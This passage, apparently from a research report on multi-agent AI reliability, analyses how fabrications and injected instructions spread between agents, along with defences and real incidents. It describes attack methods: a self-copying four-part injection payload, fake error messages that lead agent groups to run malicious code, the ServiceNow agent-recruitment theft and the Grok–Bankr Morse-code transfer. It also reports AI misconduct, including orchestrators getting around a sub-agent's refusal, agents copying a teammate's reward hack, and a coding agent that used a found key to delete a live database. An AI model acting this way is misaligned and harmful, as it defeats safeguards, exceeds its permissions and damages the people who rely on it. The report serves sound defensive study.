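The second weakness is that the spread of an error depends on where it enters. In both star frameworks, an error planted with the orchestrator infected every agent. When the error started with a sub-agent, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A sub-agent's error has to get past the orchestrator to reach the other sub-agents, whereas the orchestrator's errors go directly to all of them. A company with a limited budget for checking therefore has good reason to spend more of it on the orchestrator.

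The third weakness, which they call consensus inertia, is that an error becomes harder to reverse over time. A correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of work that used the false claim, one at step 4 after 2.9, and one at step 6 after 3.9. Later corrections therefore leave more work to redo, but this doesn't show that the agents resist correction, because there would be more to redo even if every agent accepted the correction at once.

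The near-total infection rates also depend on where the notice was, because an agent has more reason to follow its own instructions than a statement in another agent's message. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it reached the final product. In most settings it almost never did, but the rate reached 46.7% on one set of tasks in MetaGPT. When they presented the claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix, it reached the final product in 77–100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the rate was 32–52%.

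A model may state an invented fact with authority by chance, but an attacker can choose authoritative wording on purpose. Errors stated without that authority can still spread far, as they did in Singh and Pawar's financial reports. The agents there had no documents to check, whereas Xie and colleagues' tasks required agents to use tools or outside sources, which may have helped them ignore a plain falsehood.

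### Tracking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues' defence is a software layer that intercepts every message without changing the topology. It splits the message into single factual claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record and returns any that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite them. If a claim still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the software removes it and sends the rest of the message.

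Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The fastest mode passes these claims on with a warning label. The balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, such as orchestrators, and the strict mode verifies them all. Verification combines a search of a purpose-built knowledge base with a judgement by GPT-4o-mini.

According to the abstract, the layer prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs across its modes. The 89% is the fastest mode's average over three frameworks and three kinds of attack, while the balanced and strict modes averaged 93% and 94%. Some individual results were much worse. In LangGraph, the fastest mode kept the final product clean in only 58.3% of runs when the false claim looked like company policy, and each of the three modes did so in 76.7% of runs against fake security warnings.

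Blocking claims was essential. When Xie and colleagues let the software check claims but not block them, only 3.1% of runs ended without infection, about the same as the 2.2% with no defence. Singh and Pawar's end check had the same limitation.

Blocking too much can also stop agents from producing a usable result. Two rival defences, one that replaced whole messages and one that restricted which agent could act next, prevented infection in 79% and 76% of runs. But only 11% and 16% of their runs produced a usable, uninfected result, compared with 88% for the fastest mode of the claim tracker. The tracker used more tokens than asking agents to review their own messages, which took about 13,000 per safe result and prevented infection in 32% of runs. The tracker's fastest mode used about 21,000 tokens per safe result, and its strict mode used about 58,000.

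The contagion model roughly describes what the tracker does. In LangGraph, the strict mode lowered the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the final share of infected agents fell from 80% to 4%. But the growth condition holds even in the defended group because the fitted δ is zero, so a group with 4% infection would count as one in which errors grow.

Like Singh and Pawar's gates, the tracker needs something to compare a claim with. The manufacturer has no past payments on record for a new supplier, so the first account number would neither match nor contradict anything. The fastest mode would label the number and pass it to the payment agent. Whether the label prevents a loss depends on what the payment agent does with labelled claims.

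### The figure of 17.2 for independent agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, appear to find a far larger effect of topology. The revised paper covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with tasks such as financial analysis, web research and software repair, and compares a single agent with four kinds of group on the same overall budget. In the "independent" design, three agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator reviews the answers first. According to the abstract, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while central coordination limits this to 4.4 times.

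These numbers can't be ratios of failure rates. The single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and failed on 53.4%, so even a group that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The independent groups failed on 63.0% of tasks, or 1.18 times as often as the single agents.

In the revised paper, Kim and colleagues separate two measures. The task-level factor is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and it is about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which are meant to capture the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in each run's logs. That definition is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The independent agents send each other no messages and have a coordination failure rate of 0% in the paper's breakdown of errors, yet their trace-level factor is the highest of any design.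 They also took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

The paper also reports that independent groups made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents, while designs with some form of cross-checking made 22.7% fewer on average.

| Compared with a single agent | Independent agents | Central orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-level factor | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Failure rate, calculated from average success | 1.18 times | 1.01 times |
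| Factual errors | 4.6% more | 22.7% fewer (average of all designs with cross-checking) |

The last row is the most relevant to fabrications, and it favours an orchestrator that reviews its sub-agents' work, as does the breakdown by type of error. Agents contradicted themselves or their premises in 9.1% of cases with an orchestrator and 16.8% without one. Calculations drifted from the correct value in 18.3% of cases with an orchestrator and 23.2% without. These improvements are useful but much smaller than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

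Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well a system will do. On configurations not used to fit it, the model accounts for about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). An earlier version of the paper, with 180 configurations, reported an R² of 0.513. A simpler model that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The trace-level factor has no clear effect by itself (p = 0.658), but it does in combination with the single agent's success rate.

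The effect of a central orchestrator depends heavily on the type of task. It raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, where agents could research separate parts of a question. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, it cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%. Adding an orchestrator may therefore reduce some errors and still lower the system's success rate.

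### An upper limit on amplification

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) contains a theorem that gives another reason not to read 17.2 as an error rate. Suppose n agents each do one part of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and the result fails if any error survives. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is never more than n × p, so the group fails at most n times as often as one agent doing one part. If a reviewer catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls from n times to n × (1 − d) times.

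In Banu's example, three agents write code and each makes an error 10% of the time. The combined code fails 27.1% of the time, 2.71 times the rate for a single agent. A reviewer that catches half the errors lowers the failure rate to about 14.3% and the amplification to 1.43. Kim and colleagues' independent groups also had three agents, so under this formula their amplification would be at most 3. Banu acknowledges that Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are not estimates from the formula and uses them only to support the ranking of the two designs.

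The theorem assumes that errors are independent, but its upper limit holds even if they aren't, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. The limit does require each agent's error rate to stay the same when the agent joins the group. That rate may change when agents read each other's drafts, as it did in Gong and colleagues' experiment.

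The "amplification" is also less alarming than it sounds. Banu divides the failure rate of the whole job by the error rate for one part. A single agent that wrote all three parts, with the same 10% chance of error on each, would also fail 27.1% of the time, so the extra failures come from the amount of work rather than from dividing it among agents.

### Loops that correct errors, and agents that trust too much

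In the contagion model, a loop gives an error more chances to spread. A loop can also return an error to an agent that can fix it. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MAS-FIRE* by introducing 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems. To imitate a hallucination, for example, they replaced a correct fact in an agent's output with a plausible false one, or deleted a word such as "likely" so that a guess became a firm statement.

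Designs that send work back for revision neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, gives robustness scores of 79–91% for the iterative designs. The three systems are separate software with their own roles and prompts, so the loops may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests why Xie and colleagues' codeword test is a poor guide to the value of feedback, since reviewing work again can help only if there is something wrong to notice. In their model, a link back to an earlier agent may raise the recovery rate δ as well as give the claim another route.

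A loop is less useful if its agents don't check what they receive. One fault that Jia and colleagues tested, "blind trust", adds an instruction to treat everything from a particular agent as absolute truth. Meiklejohn reports that GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness under this fault, while DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model on most benchmarks, scored 70.6%. This is probably because GPT-5 follows instructions more strictly, including bad ones. The test therefore measures how strictly a model follows an explicit instruction to trust another agent, and a company can avoid this particular fault by not writing such an instruction.

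Newer models may copy their teammates even when their instructions forbid it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the six frontier models tested, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

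## How injected instructions pass from one agent to the next

Attackers often can't directly reach the agents that can do the most damage. In the invoice example, the payment agent reads only what the orchestrator sends it. But anyone can send the manufacturer an invoice, and the reader agent will open it. If the reader agent's report then leads the orchestrator to give the payment agent a wrong instruction, the attacker has reached the payment agent indirectly.

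### From a document to an action

Suppose the manufacturer adds a records agent, which can change suppliers' bank details. An attacker sends an invoice in a supplier's name, with a note that the supplier has changed banks and that its new account must be on file before the invoice can be processed.

The reader agent summarises the invoice and includes the note, as any good summary would. The orchestrator receives this as an obstacle reported by one of its own sub-agents, so it tells the records agent to update the account. The records agent takes its orders from the orchestrator, so it makes the change, and the next payment goes to the attacker. The trading agent Bankr made a real transfer in a similar way when it acted on a post from the chatbot Grok.

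None of the manufacturer's agents has broken a rule. Training the reader agent to ignore commands in documents wouldn't necessarily help, because it only reported what the note said. The orchestrator might have trusted a stranger's invoice less, but it read a report from inside the company.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) call a sub-agent a "confused deputy" when it receives an attacker's request as untrusted text and passes it on as its own trusted output. They also distinguish data, such as the amount on an invoice, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide which agent to call next, so planted text that looks like a progress report can redirect the work even if every agent handles the data carefully.

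Injected instructions can survive when an agent passes on a summary instead of the whole document. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write, in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, that "the summary includes the injection". They were writing about systems that summarise their own history, but a sub-agent's report has the same weakness. Summarising can also disguise the planted text. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) sent malicious instructions into a simulated group of agents, which mostly passed them on in new words. A filter that looks for the attacker's original wording would miss most of those messages.

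### Malicious code that individual agents refuse to run

In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues tested this path on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three of the open-source frameworks in which Xie and colleagues later planted their outdated notice. A user asked the system to open a web page or file containing a fake error message, which made running a program look necessary. The program would have given the attacker control of the user's computer. The researchers stopped the program just before it ran and counted the attack as successful whenever the system would have run it.

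The table gives the success rates with GPT-4o. AutoGen appears three times because it offers three ways of deciding which agent acts next. Each web result comes from 60 trials, ten for each combination of two wordings of the user's request and three error messages.

| Orchestrator | Attack from a web page | Attack from a local file |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 97% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 95% |
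| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 87% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 68% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 8% |

MetaGPT had the highest rate for web pages and by far the lowest for local files, so the results don't support a ranking of the frameworks by safety. The paper's averages across models should also be treated with caution. The paper reports an average of 58% for web attacks on Round Robin, but the four models' rates range from 60% to 100%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

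GPT-4o was much safer when the user openly asked it to run such code. It refused 72% of these requests and never carried one out. Three injection templates from earlier research worked at most 1% of the time across the orchestrators tested. These results for three known templates are weak evidence that the agents could resist injection in general. The attack is a kind of indirect prompt injection in the usual, broader sense of the term, although Triedman and colleagues conclude that the two differ.

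The logs show that a group of agents can do what one member has refused to do. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce anything malicious. The agent that reads files then wrote a malicious script, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran the script. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

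A refusal protects the user only if the orchestrator receives it and treats it as final. These orchestrators tended to look for another way to finish the job, which is useful when a page fails to load but dangerous when an agent has good reason to stop. In another AutoGen run, the user asked only for a description of a harmless file. The system described it, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

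### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker who wants several agents to cooperate needs text that still works after each handoff, whereas a false error message has to influence only one or two decisions. Earlier in 2024, other researchers had shown a "worm" that spread between different users' email assistants. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) applied the idea within a single system, where one agent passes the injected instructions to the next.

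The planted text has four parts. The first makes the agent abandon its own task, and the second assigns jobs according to each agent's role. The third is a shared note that collects information from the agents, so one with database access can pass records to one that can send them out. The fourth makes each agent copy the whole text to the next agent. The last agent can omit the copy so that the user doesn't see it.

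Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in chains that began with an agent reading an email, a PDF or a web page. They compared the self-copying text with a simpler version that told the first agent to relay one instruction. Triedman and colleagues report that the self-copying version succeeded over 80% of the time with GPT-4o. When all agents could see the full message history, it did about 14% better than the simpler version with GPT-4o for scams, malware and manipulated content, and succeeded roughly three times as often with GPT-3.5. For data theft, which requires at least three agents to do different jobs, the simpler version did slightly better in longer chains, probably because copying gave each agent more chances to make a mistake.

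Self-copying made the most difference when each agent saw only part of the history. The self-copying version then succeeded about 20% less often than with full histories, while the simpler version had trouble spreading past two agents. Passing on less of the history makes a fabricated number harder to check, as in Singh and Pawar's chain, but it also hinders injections.

GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising the attack. Among the self-copying attacks that failed, GPT-4o had ignored the planted text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often tried to comply but made mistakes. GPT-4o was still more dangerous overall, because it made fewer mistakes once infected. Lee and Tiwari concluded that stronger models are not inherently safer, which was a fair conclusion to draw from these two models in 2024.

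Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. All 10 agents in the smallest town were infected by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 in the largest by about turn 11. They describe the spread as more efficient in larger populations, but doubling is enough to explain it. If each infected agent talks to one other agent per turn, the number infected can at most double each turn, so 10 agents need at least four turns and 50 need at least six.

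The spread depended on which memories the agents recalled. Each agent recalled three at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a language model assigned. The planted text included a request for the top score. GPT-4o rated the text 10 out of 10 with the request and 1.94 without it. Without the request, the infection died out after about three turns.

As a defence, Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that sent it. This alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%, but no attack got through when they combined it with special characters marking text from other agents. The special characters alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari adapted the planted text. A defence that stops every attack in a fixed set may therefore still fail against an attacker who can revise them.

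### Agents that recruit stronger agents

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed a similar weakness in software from ServiceNow, which companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find each other and share work, and AppOmni found that an attacker could use this feature to turn a harmless agent into a route to more powerful ones.

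Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The standard language models supported agent discovery, agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and every published agent was visible to its teammates. Aaron Costello, the researcher who found the problem, writes that most users and even administrators don't know about the components that match agents to tasks in the background.

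Costello set up a user who could create tickets but could not read other people's. This user wrote a ticket with instructions in plain view in its description. An administrator then asked an agent to deal with the ticket. That agent could only read and categorise tickets, so it got help from one that could edit records. The second agent opened a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

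The theft worked because the agents had the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. The categorising agent had few tools, but it had these permissions too. In other tests, Costello used the same approach to give administrator rights to an attacker's account and to send data out by email.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that these behaviours were intentional, and updated its documentation to explain them more clearly. Costello agreed that the system was working as designed, but told The Hacker News that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but ServiceNow's confirmation removes most of the doubt about the facts.

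The default settings let the agents find each other, but the attack also required tools that ran without a person's approval. AppOmni therefore advises companies to require approval before an agent changes records or sends email, and to put agents with different duties in separate teams. In its reply, ServiceNow leaves these changes to its customers, who need to know about the risk before they can act on it.

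### How well current models resist

Late-2026 models resist planted instructions far better than the ones in these experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections per query, up from 96.23% before, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. OpenAI used automated attacks both to train the model and to run this test, so Astra may do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

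In a less favorable outside test, the security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on coding agents, agents with tools and agents that operate a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's result includes the effect of OpenAI's additional safeguards. Anthropic had reported in June that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

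OpenAI also tested how models respond to messages that appear to come from other agents. It placed a message board where the model would come across it, with posts telling the model to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra followed them in none, though it interacted with the board in 27%. OpenAI notes that its measurements exclude communication between agents working for the same user, as agents in a company's chain usually do.

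In a chain of agents, nearly all injections arrive through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted these attacks less well than attacks typed into a chat.

A perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that the manufacturer's chain of agents is safe, because the tests mostly measure whether a single model obeys planted text. In the example of the changed bank details, the reader agent reports the note accurately without obeying it, and the harm occurs when the orchestrator acts on that report.

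### Repeated attempts and longer chains

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Banu's formula for independent errors, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds, where p is the chance for each attempt. At Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 50% chance in 330. At the earlier rate of 3.77%, an attacker would have had a 50% chance after 18 attempts. This is a large improvement, but sending 330 emails still costs an attacker very little.

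Independence is again a doubtful assumption. VentureBeat reports on February 2026 tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, a single attempt on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts were independent, the chance would have passed that level by the eighth. Attacks apparently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so the formula overstates how much an attacker gains by trying the same target again. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

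An attacker can also spread the attempts over many companies. If 1,000 companies each receive one attack and the success rate is 0.21%, about two will succeed on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The attacker's text would have to be as effective as that in OpenAI's test, but automation makes that easier. OpenAI found that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

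A longer chain can help or hinder an attack. Self-copying text may have to work on every agent. If each agent follows it 10% of the time, it gets through three agents only once in 1,000 tries. But when several agents read outside material and the attacker needs to fool only one, each reader adds another chance. If three agents instead of one open each of 100 malicious invoices, the attacker gets 300 attempts instead of 100. At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, the chance of at least one success rises from 19% to 47%.

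Giving the manufacturer's checking agent its own copy of the invoice also creates a risk, because an attacker could then plant text in the invoice that addresses the checking agent directly.

### What suspicion costs

A company could also make its agents more suspicious of each other's messages. Peigné and colleagues measured how this affects cooperation. They simulated a research laboratory run by seven agents, sent one of them an instruction to do something destructive, and counted the runs in which the group didn't carry it out. They ran 36 simulations per defence with each of five OpenAI models.

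Some agents had standing instructions to beware of suspicious messages, and some of these agents were also told to act against the spread of such messages. Others had a "vaccine", a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents with the same defences odd but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted.

| Defence | Runs without the destructive act | Harmless odd requests accepted |
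|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Warning to beware | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Warning to beware and act | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings prevented about half of the destructive outcomes, but the agents also refused many more harmless requests. The effect was strongest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which never carried out the destructive act with either warning. Its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the milder warning and 16.7% with the stronger one. GPT-3.5's security instead fell from 86.1% to 72.2% or 66.7%, depending on the warning.

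The false memories gave similar protection without measurably reducing cooperation. An example of a malicious message may show an agent what to look for, whereas a general warning makes anything unusual look suspect. The experiment is limited because Peigné and colleagues changed the agents' instructions and memories but didn't train the models to be suspicious. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation, and all five models are now old.

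Newer evidence on trained models is limited. Reco, a security vendor, compared Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on a set of attacks and found nearly identical safety scores. Fable 5 returned an empty reply 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained its refusal. Since the test consisted of attacks, it doesn't show how often Fable 5 would reject legitimate work. But an orchestrator that receives an empty reply can't tell an attack from a malfunction, and may assign the task to another agent.

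OpenAI says it trains its models to resist injections without losing the ability to complete legitimate tasks. In the manufacturer's case, the agent would have to tell a false notice of new bank details from a real one. Suppliers do change banks, and an agent that ignored every notice of a change would keep sending money to closed accounts.

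## Incidents in which an agent's output was acted on and caused losses

A false account number in the reader agent's report causes the manufacturer a loss only if the payment agent has authority to send money, nobody confirms the details first, and the bank can't easily reverse the transfer. If the payment agent could only prepare transfers for a clerk to send, or if someone phoned the supplier about the number, the same error would waste only a few minutes. This applies equally to fabrications and injections, but the clearest public example of a loss involving a chain of two AI systems began with an injection.

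### The Grok and Bankr transfer

On 4 May 2026, the trading bot Bankr sent 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok to a stranger's wallet. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and it accepts requests posted to it from that account as orders to make trades and transfers with the wallet.

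John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* reports that Grok's wallet could make only limited transfers by default. The attacker first sent it a Bankr Club Membership, a digital token that works like a membership card. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, this unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions. People can generally send a token to any wallet on a public blockchain without the owner's agreement, so Bankr had tied the wallet's transfer limits to something an outsider could change.

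An outsider had already widened the wallet's permissions once, with no apparent ill intent. *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (The Block, 2025) reports that DRB was created in March 2025, when a user asked Grok to name a new cryptocurrency. At the time, an account needed 5 million Bankr tokens to launch one, and Grok's wallet didn't have enough. Someone from the Bankr community sent the missing tokens, and the launch went ahead.

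After the gift in May 2026, the attacker posted a message in Morse code. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says that the attacker reportedly asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankr. Grok replied publicly with the English translation, which was an instruction to send the DRB, and included the tag that alerts Bankr's bot. The bot then made the transfer. The original post has disappeared, so the fullest account, CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, relies on other posts about it and on the blockchain record of the payment. The original post may also have used other tricks to disguise the command.

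The attacker needed Grok to post the instruction because Bankr spends from the wallet assigned to whichever account posts the order. If the attacker had posted the plain instruction directly, the money would have come from the attacker's own wallet. Bankr's bot correctly identified Grok's account as the poster, but it didn't check whether anyone responsible for that account wanted the transfer.

Grok had translated something, which people ask chatbots to do every day. As with the note about changed bank details in the manufacturer's invoice, the text became dangerous when another agent acted on it. Nobody seems to have designed Grok and Bankr to work as a chain. They formed one because Bankr gives a wallet to any account that interacts with it, and Grok replies to strangers.

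### What came back, and who controlled the wallet

Estimates of the loss vary. CryptoSlate valued the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000 at the time of the transfer, and BeInCrypto at about $174,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives both $150,000–200,000 and $155,000–180,000, but an AI system wrote the entry, so it adds little to the news reports.

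The recipient quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, later said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the rest would be discussed with the DRB community, the people who hold and promote the token. If the tokens were worth $174,000, the missing fifth was about $35,000. CryptoSlate also cites reports that the attacker kept some of the money as an informal "bug bounty", the reward companies pay people for reporting security flaws.

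A group called the DRB Task Force rejected that description and called the transfer theft. It also disputed the account of the refund, saying the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had found out his personal details. Either way, the refund depended on what people did after the transfer, because no bank can recall a payment once a wallet has signed and broadcast it on a blockchain. The victim has to rely on the recipient's cooperation, public pressure or the police.

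It is harder to establish who controlled the wallet. Bankr said that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet", and that it neither held the funds nor had the keys. 0xDeployer added that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Yet BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer, so Bankr's software could spend from the wallet even if the company didn't own what was in it. In practice, so could anyone who got Grok to post the right sentence. Establishing who could have prevented such a transfer doesn't settle who must repay it. Neither CryptoSlate nor BeInCrypto quotes a response from xAI.

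Bankr already offered some of the settings that might have prevented the loss. Its documentation describes a read-only mode and lists of approved recipients, and CryptoSlate argues that such a list, a spending limit or a request for human confirmation would have changed the outcome. But these settings help only if someone turns them on, which is unlikely when a wallet is created automatically for an account whose owner may never have asked for one.

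### A safeguard that disappeared

Bankr had seen the danger more than a year before. Peaster (2025) reports in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* that on 7 March 2025, the day DRB launched, a user manipulated Grok into handing over trading fees of about 4 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), then worth less than $10,000. In response, Bankr stopped answering Grok. By the following week, the wallet had collected more than $600,000 in further fees.

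The cut-off is better documented than the theft. The Block and ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* both report it, but they connect it to the 17 cryptocurrencies that users had launched through Grok by then, and neither mentions stolen fees. The founder told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet and safeguard its funds", which fits either version.

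Bankr's developers had built a block on Grok into an earlier version of their agent. 0xDeployer says the block was meant to stop one language model from injecting instructions into another, but was left out of a later rewrite of the software. The company had therefore accidentally reopened a route it had already identified and closed. After the May transfer, Bankr added a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed other owners to a setting that stops the bot from acting on replies posted on X.

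### Losses and near misses without an attacker

Fabrications are harder to find in the public record. The table lists four candidates, none of which involved a known attacker.

| Case | Who or what acted on the error | Was it a fabrication? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence report on a Chinese ship | Military personnel | Probably | Officials stopped the operation |
| KPMG's report on AI in business | No known action by readers | Yes | KPMG withdrew the report |
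| Deleted company database | The agent that made the error | Doubtful | The host later recovered the data |
| Invented software package | Apparently other agents | Yes | No known loss |

The first incident had by far the highest stakes. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reproduces a long passage of CNN's text, adds that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials checked the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the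 cargo.

Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) gives CNN's account of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

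The error passed through AI twice, but a person carried it from the first step to the second, and people prepared to act on it. The second step was similar to the work of the writer agent in Singh and Pawar's experiment, which turned a wrong figure into a fluent financial report. Readers are more likely to question a chatbot's guess about a manifest than the same guess in the format of an ordinary intelligence report, which looks as if an analyst has already checked it.

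The kind of error is less clear. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", and nobody has suggested that an outsider planted anything, so it fits the broad definition of a hallucination. But the chatbot might have either invented a detail or drawn a bad conclusion from ambiguous intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* notes that CNN couldn't find out what the cargo was, which makes these two errors hard to tell apart from outside.

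The whole account also depends on four anonymous sources, and both the Pentagon and the command declined to comment. The Jerusalem Post's retelling credits a special operations analyst with finding the error, whereas the CNN passage says that officials found it when they examined the analyst's work. The difference matters because, in CNN's version, the people about to act on the error caught it after the person who used the chatbot had missed it.

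The stakes were much lower when the consulting firm KPMG published *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*, a report on how businesses use AI. According to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), the research group GPTZero found numerous AI-generated errors and false claims in the report's case studies, and KPMG withdrew it after the Financial Times covered the findings. The fabrications went from an AI system to human readers. There is no sign that anyone made a costly decision because of them, and the loss was mostly to KPMG's reputation.

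The article is mainly about the Pentagon, which now uses AI to write some of the reports that Congress requires of it. Congress relies on such reports to oversee military spending and has the power to act on them. It isn't clear how the Pentagon checks the AI-written reports for accuracy.

### A deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working on a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also erased the recent backups. Railway later recovered the data.

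When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only the test version would be affected and hadn't checked. If that is accurate, the agent acted on an unsupported belief, which resembles a hallucination. But a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action, since the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. The agent may have chosen a reckless fix without any false belief about what it would delete.

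In both versions, the error went straight from one agent to a tool, which carried out the request, and no second agent was involved. The other conditions for a loss were all present, because the key had permission to delete live data and Railway's system didn't ask anyone to confirm. The command would have done the same damage if an injected instruction had prompted it, so this case supports limits on what agents can do more than it supports better checks on what they state.

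### Invented software packages

The closest match to one agent acting on another's fabrication comes from programming. Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made code that they download by name from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) examined 576,000 code samples written by 16 models and found that nearly 20% of the packages the models recommended were invented. Those models are old, and current ones may well do better.

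An attacker can register a package name that a model has invented and put malicious code behind it. Until someone registers the name, the download fails and does no harm. The attack works because models often invent the same names again. When Spracklen and colleagues reran a sample of the prompts that had produced invented packages ten times each, 43% of the invented names came up every time. An attacker can therefore ask a popular model for recommendations, register the names that don't exist, and wait for other people to get the same advice.

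In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido described a made-up package name that had spread through instruction files for coding agents. These files contain instructions for a particular kind of job, including which commands to run. A model had written a batch of them, and one included a command to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People copied the files into their own projects, and the name reached more than 200 code repositories. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could, and then saw a few downloads a day, apparently from agents following the instructions.

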